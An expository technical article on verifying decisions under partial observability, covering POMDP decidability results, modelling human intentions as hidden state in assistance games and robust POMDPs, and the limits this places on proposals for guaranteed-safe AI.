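A hierarchical automaton can model such wear. Each state has a level, and each action leads to at most one possible next state on the same level, with all others on higher levels. A run can therefore move up but never back down, like damage that nobody repairs. Checking whether an automaton is hierarchical takes polynomial time. The automaton built from the Post correspondence problem is hierarchical, since its undecided coins can only become decided, so the threshold problem remains undecidable even here. But Rohit Chadha, Prasad Sistla and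 Mahesh Viswanathan proved in 2018 that the value of a hierarchical automaton can be approximated, so the obstacle is again the exact comparison with the threshold.

The value 1 problem is PSPACE-complete for leaktight automata, which include the hierarchical ones. The algorithm of Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj starts with a table for each action, showing which states can lead to which but not the probabilities. It then builds new tables in two ways until no more appear. It multiplies two tables, which corresponds to playing one word after another. If multiplying a table by itself leaves it unchanged, the algorithm also adds a table for repeating the table's word forever, which keeps only the moves into states that the run can always return to.

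Suppose one action moves a run from the start to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The table for this action allows both outcomes, but the table for endless repetition allows only the target, so the algorithm correctly finds that the value is 1. The algorithm's "yes" answers are correct for every automaton, but its "no" answers are reliable only if the automaton is leaktight, meaning it has no leaks. A leak is roughly a move between two otherwise separate groups of states whose probability vanishes within each round but adds up over many rounds. The machine that amplifies an advantage has leaks because, with n simulations per round, the probabilities 0.6ⁿ and 0.4ⁿ both vanish as n grows, while their ratio decides the outcome. An extended version of the algorithm tests whether an automaton is leaktight.

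These results apply to agents that receive no observations. For a machine whose wear is hidden and whose readings are noisy, a hierarchical structure alone is not enough to give an algorithm, and the model is not posterior-deterministic because the wear is random.

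## What changes when the hidden state is a person's intention?

In a POMDP, a person's intention is a hidden part of the state that the agent has to infer from what the person does, as with the pedestrian in the crossing example. A hidden intention is mathematically no different from a hidden crack in a machine, so all the earlier results apply. What a verifier can prove depends mainly on whether the intention can change without the agent noticing.

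### Adding a goal to the state

If the visible world has |S| configurations and the person has one of |Θ| possible goals, the combined model has |S| · |Θ| states. A POMDP whose state splits into a visible and a hidden part is called a mixed-observability MDP. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) uses one for a robot that works with a human teammate, where the hidden part is the teammate's "type". The method groups recorded demonstrations by type and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group. It assumes that the type stays constant during a demonstration. Once the robot knows the type, it faces an ordinary MDP.

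Fijalkow and colleagues note that researchers also use POMDPs for collision avoidance in vehicles and for dialogue systems that infer what a user wants from noisy speech recognition. In both applications, the number of possible goals can grow quickly. A car that faces ten pedestrians, each heading for one of four places, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of intentions to consider for every visible configuration. A telephone timetable service with 100 stations and 24 possible departure hours has 100 · 99 · 24 = 237,600 possible goals for a single caller.

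If the pedestrians choose independently and each signal concerns only one of them, the joint belief is a product of ten separate beliefs, so the car can store 40 numbers instead of a million. Tracking the intentions then takes little computation, but planning is still hard because the best action may depend on all ten beliefs together.

### Intentions that change unseen

If the intention never changes and the agent sees everything else, the model is posterior-deterministic, so an algorithm can approximate its reachability value. The same is true if the intention changes as a known function of the state, the action and the observation. For example, a pedestrian might always decide to cross when the light turns green. The intention can even change at random if the agent can see each change, as when pedestrians step back from the kerb exactly when they give up on crossing. But the model is not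 posterior-deterministic if a caller who wants the nine o'clock train hears that it is full and silently settles on ten or eleven at random.

In variant D of the crossing example, the pedestrian changes their mind with probability 0.1 during each watch. The signal then reflects the new intention and is right with probability 0.85. Watching carries no penalty, and the intention stays fixed while the car acts. If the belief in "cross" is b before a watch, the possible change of mind turns it into 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b. A "crossing" signal then turns it into

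0.85 · (0.1 + 0.8b) / (0.22 + 0.56b).

| "Crossing" signals in a row | Belief in variant A | Belief in variant D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.973 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.976 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.977 |

In variant D, older signals are weaker evidence because the pedestrian may have changed their mind since. The belief therefore depends on the order of the signals as well as the lead. Two "crossing" signals followed by a "waiting" signal give a belief of 0.52, while the same signals with "waiting" first give 0.89. In variant A, both orders give 0.85.

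The limit is (23 + √1005)/56, the point that a "crossing" signal leaves unchanged. No sequence of signals takes the belief above it, so no policy succeeds with a higher probability. But a run of identical signals of any given length eventually occurs with probability 1, so a car that waits for a long enough run can get arbitrarily close to the limit. The reachability value of variant D is therefore about 0.977, and no policy attains it.

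Variant D is not posterior-deterministic, because a pedestrian who is known to want to cross may or may not still want to after the next signal, whichever signal it is. The approximation theorem therefore does not cover the model. A short argument still gave its exact value, so a model can fall outside a class that has an algorithm without being undecidable.

The threshold problem is undecidable for the class of all models in which a person's state of mind may change unseen, because this class includes every blind POMDP with its hidden states renamed as moods. Rote's fixed automaton, for example, can describe a person with seven moods whom an agent can influence in six ways without any feedback. A pedestrian who switches between two intentions at a fixed rate, whatever the car does, is a much simpler case. The theorem on posterior-deterministic models does not establish whether an algorithm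 exists for all models of this kind.

A modeller can sometimes restore the condition by moving the random changes into the starting state, as with the machine that can crack only during its first ten steps. If the pedestrian can change their mind only during the first 20 watches, the hidden starting state can be their whole sequence of intentions. There are 2²¹, or about two million, possible sequences.

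### A person who plans around the agent

So far, the person has been part of the environment and has acted with fixed probabilities in each state. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this stops working. A human and a robot prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich, made with bread and meat, or a soup, made with bread, meat and tomatoes, and the robot does not know which. If the human chooses ingredients only by the recipe and what is already prepared, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. But a human who expects the robot to learn might reach for the tomatoes first, to show that the goal is soup. The human's behaviour then depends on the robot's plan, so a modeller cannot write it into the transition table in advance.

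Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a two-player game, often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter θ that only the human knows.

In one of their examples, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items, and the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start, and the true value is 0.52. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot learns only that θ is above 1/2, expects it to be 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is near the middle, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first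 round to gain 3.2 in the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every such game reduces to a POMDP. The agent in this POMDP is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The hidden state is only the pair of world state and θ, so there are |S| · |Θ| states. The number of actions, however, grows exponentially with the number of possible goals, because a rule assigns a human action to each one. If each player has four options, there are 4² · 4 = 64 actions for two recipes and 4¹⁰ · 4, or about four million, for ten.

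Malik and colleagues avoid trying all the rules. Exact value iteration works backwards, so each plan it evaluates for the robot already specifies how the robot will respond to each thing the human might do. The algorithm can therefore calculate the human's best action for each goal, which leaves only the robot's four actions to try. In their experiments, this made exact solvers faster by several orders of magnitude.

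Since θ never changes and both players see the rest of the state, the coordinator's POMDP is posterior-deterministic. If there are finitely many goals, an algorithm can therefore approximate the pair's highest achievable probability of reaching a target. This probability is an upper bound on what the robot can achieve with any human, but the robot has no guarantee of reaching it if the human doesn't follow their part of the optimal pair of policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that the optimal pair depends on the human and robot coordinating perfectly before the human learns θ.

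The reduction works so well because the human's only secret is θ. If the human also privately observes things during the task, each player accumulates a history that the other does not know, and the coordinator's hidden state has to include both histories. The general model is a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each acts only on its own observations. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that its threshold problem is NEXP-complete for two agents when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. Here a solution is a pair of plans, one for each agent. With two actions, two observations and five steps, each plan contains 31 choices, so there are 2⁶², or about 5 · 10¹⁸, pairs. NEXP is known to be larger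 than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem. The same conclusion for a POMDP with a bounded horizon still depends on an unproved assumption.

Without a horizon, the decentralised problem is undecidable, because a POMDP is the special case in which the second agent has only one action.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything computed from a belief depends on the prior and on the model of how intentions produce signals. In variant B, each watch ends the run in failure with probability 0.05. If the car's designer assumes that 95% of pedestrians want to cross, the best policy is to yield at once, because this succeeds with probability 0.95 under that assumption and a policy that watches first cannot do better. But yielding at once always fails when the pedestrian means to wait. The rule "wait for a lead of two"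 succeeds with probability 0.847 whichever intention the pedestrian has, and no policy can guarantee more, because none does better on average when both intentions are equally likely.

In general, for any finite list of possible intentions, the best guarantee over the whole list equals the model's lowest value under any prior, by a minimax theorem. The prior that gives this value is called the least favourable one, and in this example it is 1/2. For posterior-deterministic models, an algorithm can therefore approximate the guarantee too. Fijalkow and colleagues show that if the probabilities in two beliefs differ by δ in total, the values differ by at most δ, so it is enough to approximate the value for a finely spaced set of priors and take the lowest result.

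Errors in the model of behaviour can matter as much as errors in the prior. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model that Malik and colleagues also use, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the option's expected value to them and β measures how reliably they choose well. If the better of two options is worth 1 more, a person with β = 1.73 chooses it with probability 0.85, which matches the signals in the crossing example. If β is 1, the probability is 0.73. A car in variant A that waits for a lead of two then succeeds with probability 0.88, not the 0.97 its designer calculated.

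A designer who distrusts exact probabilities can use a robust POMDP, where an adversary picks them from given ranges. Suppose that in variant D the chance of a change of mind can be anything from 0 to 0.1 at each watch, and that the adversary knows the intention and the signals. Always picking 0.1 gives the original variant D, so the car cannot guarantee more than 0.977. For a lower bound, let the car act as soon as two successive signals agree. Let m be its probability of success when the latest signal was right, and w when it was wrong. The worst adversary picks 0.1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so

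m = 0.9 · (0.85 + 0.15w) + 0.1 · 0.85m

w = 0.85m

and therefore m = 0.956 and w = 0.813. The first signal is right with probability 0.85, so this rule guarantees success with probability 0.934.

Latha and colleagues show that, if each range is a polytope (a shape with finitely many corners), robust POMDPs are equivalent to games between two players who each have only a partial view of the state. In the game, the agent chooses an action at each step, and then the opponent chooses among the corners of the range. By choosing at random, the opponent can produce any point in between. They also translate such games back into robust POMDPs, so allowing for any human behaviour within a range is as hard as playing against an opponent. With a finite horizon, the threshold problem remains decidable for all the objectives they study. It is undecidable for total and average reward over unlimited time,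 as it already is without an adversary.

A hidden-model POMDP consists of a finite list of complete POMDPs, one of which is correct throughout, but the agent doesn't know which. For example, one model might describe a pedestrian who never wavers, and another a pedestrian who behaves as in variant D. The agent can gradually learn which model is correct, whereas it can't rely on such learning when an adversary can pick new probabilities at every step. Given a prior over the list, the models combine into one POMDP whose hidden state includes which model is correct. This combined POMDP is posterior-deterministic if every model on the list is.

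### Hidden state in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove quantitative safety guarantees for advanced AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say such a guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. They recognise that harm may depend on unobserved variables, and in their self-driving car example, the world model includes people's preferences and objectives. They also discuss assistance games as a source of specifications, and note that these games require assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. But their sections on the three components do not discuss POMDPs or how hidden state makes verification harder.

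Their main suggestion is to model human behaviour as nondeterministic. The world model specifies a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for each of them. How hard this is depends on what the people in the model may know.

Suppose the pedestrian can change their mind at will before every signal, and the car again acts as soon as two successive signals agree. A pedestrian who knows what the car's sensors reported can always make the car fail, by keeping their intention opposite to the latest signal. Any matching signal is then wrong. A pedestrian who does not know the reports does the most damage by changing their mind every time, and the car still succeeds with probability 0.15, because it succeeds whenever its first signal was wrong. (Acting on the first signal succeeds with probability 0.85 against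 both, so with such pedestrians it is a mistake to wait for confirmation.)

If the AI system is a finite-state controller and the people may react to everything, including hidden variables and the controller's memory, the model is an ordinary MDP, and a verifier can compute the worst case in polynomial time. The result is sound but may be far too pessimistic. If people may react only to what they can observe, the verifier has to bound the worst case over all policies based on those partial observations. When the worst case is the probability of eventually reaching a disaster, no algorithm can compute it for every model, even approximately.

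When a proof is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm that converges as computing resources grow. In the half-blind case, searching through longer and longer plans gives such estimates, but they approach the true worst case from below, so each may be far too low.

If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model of a person that is wrong with probability 0.01 per step, this lower bound is only about 0.605 after 50 steps.

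The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme along these lines. In *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann (2026), proposes a common mathematical language for world models that can express random and nondeterministic behaviour, infinite state spaces, and both known and unknown probabilities. Proposed applications include robots in human environments. Ammann also proposes checking, while a system runs, whether observations are consistent with the model. The document does not mention partial observability or hidden states. A language that general could presumably express POMDPs, but that would not make their worst cases computable.

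ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the proof certificates its programme wants as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. If a finite-state controller acts in a finite POMDP and no other choices are left open, the combination is a finite Markov chain, so such arguments always exist. Hidden state becomes an obstacle when the world model also leaves choices to people who see only part of the state.

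### Does the worst case matter in practice?

One can object that undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every model, while a verifier only has to handle particular ones. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but engineers still prove programs correct. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

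The objection is right for much of this subject. Short arguments settled variants B and D, and PRISM and Storm compute sound bounds for many other models. Designing a controller to reach a goal also resembles program verification, because if any policy exceeds the required probability, some finite-state controller does too, and a calculation can prove that the controller exceeds it.

The comparison is weaker for claims about every policy of a person or an attacker. Programmers write the code and the proof together and can rewrite code that is hard to prove correct, but a verifier cannot change how a pedestrian behaves. Replacing a wavering intention with a fixed one gives a model that the theorem covers, but it changes the answer. After three "crossing" signals in a row, a car built on variant A estimates a 0.005 probability that yielding will fail, while in variant D the probability is 0.027,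 about five times as high.

A verifier can instead simplify in the safe direction, for example by letting the person see more than they really can. The resulting bound is sound but may be useless. For the large Refuel model, the upper bound is 0.99, while the best known controller achieves 0.24. Researchers have not established how often realistic models of people are hard in this way, so for now a verifier has to check each model. A developer who promises a proof before deployment therefore also needs a plan in case the search finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.
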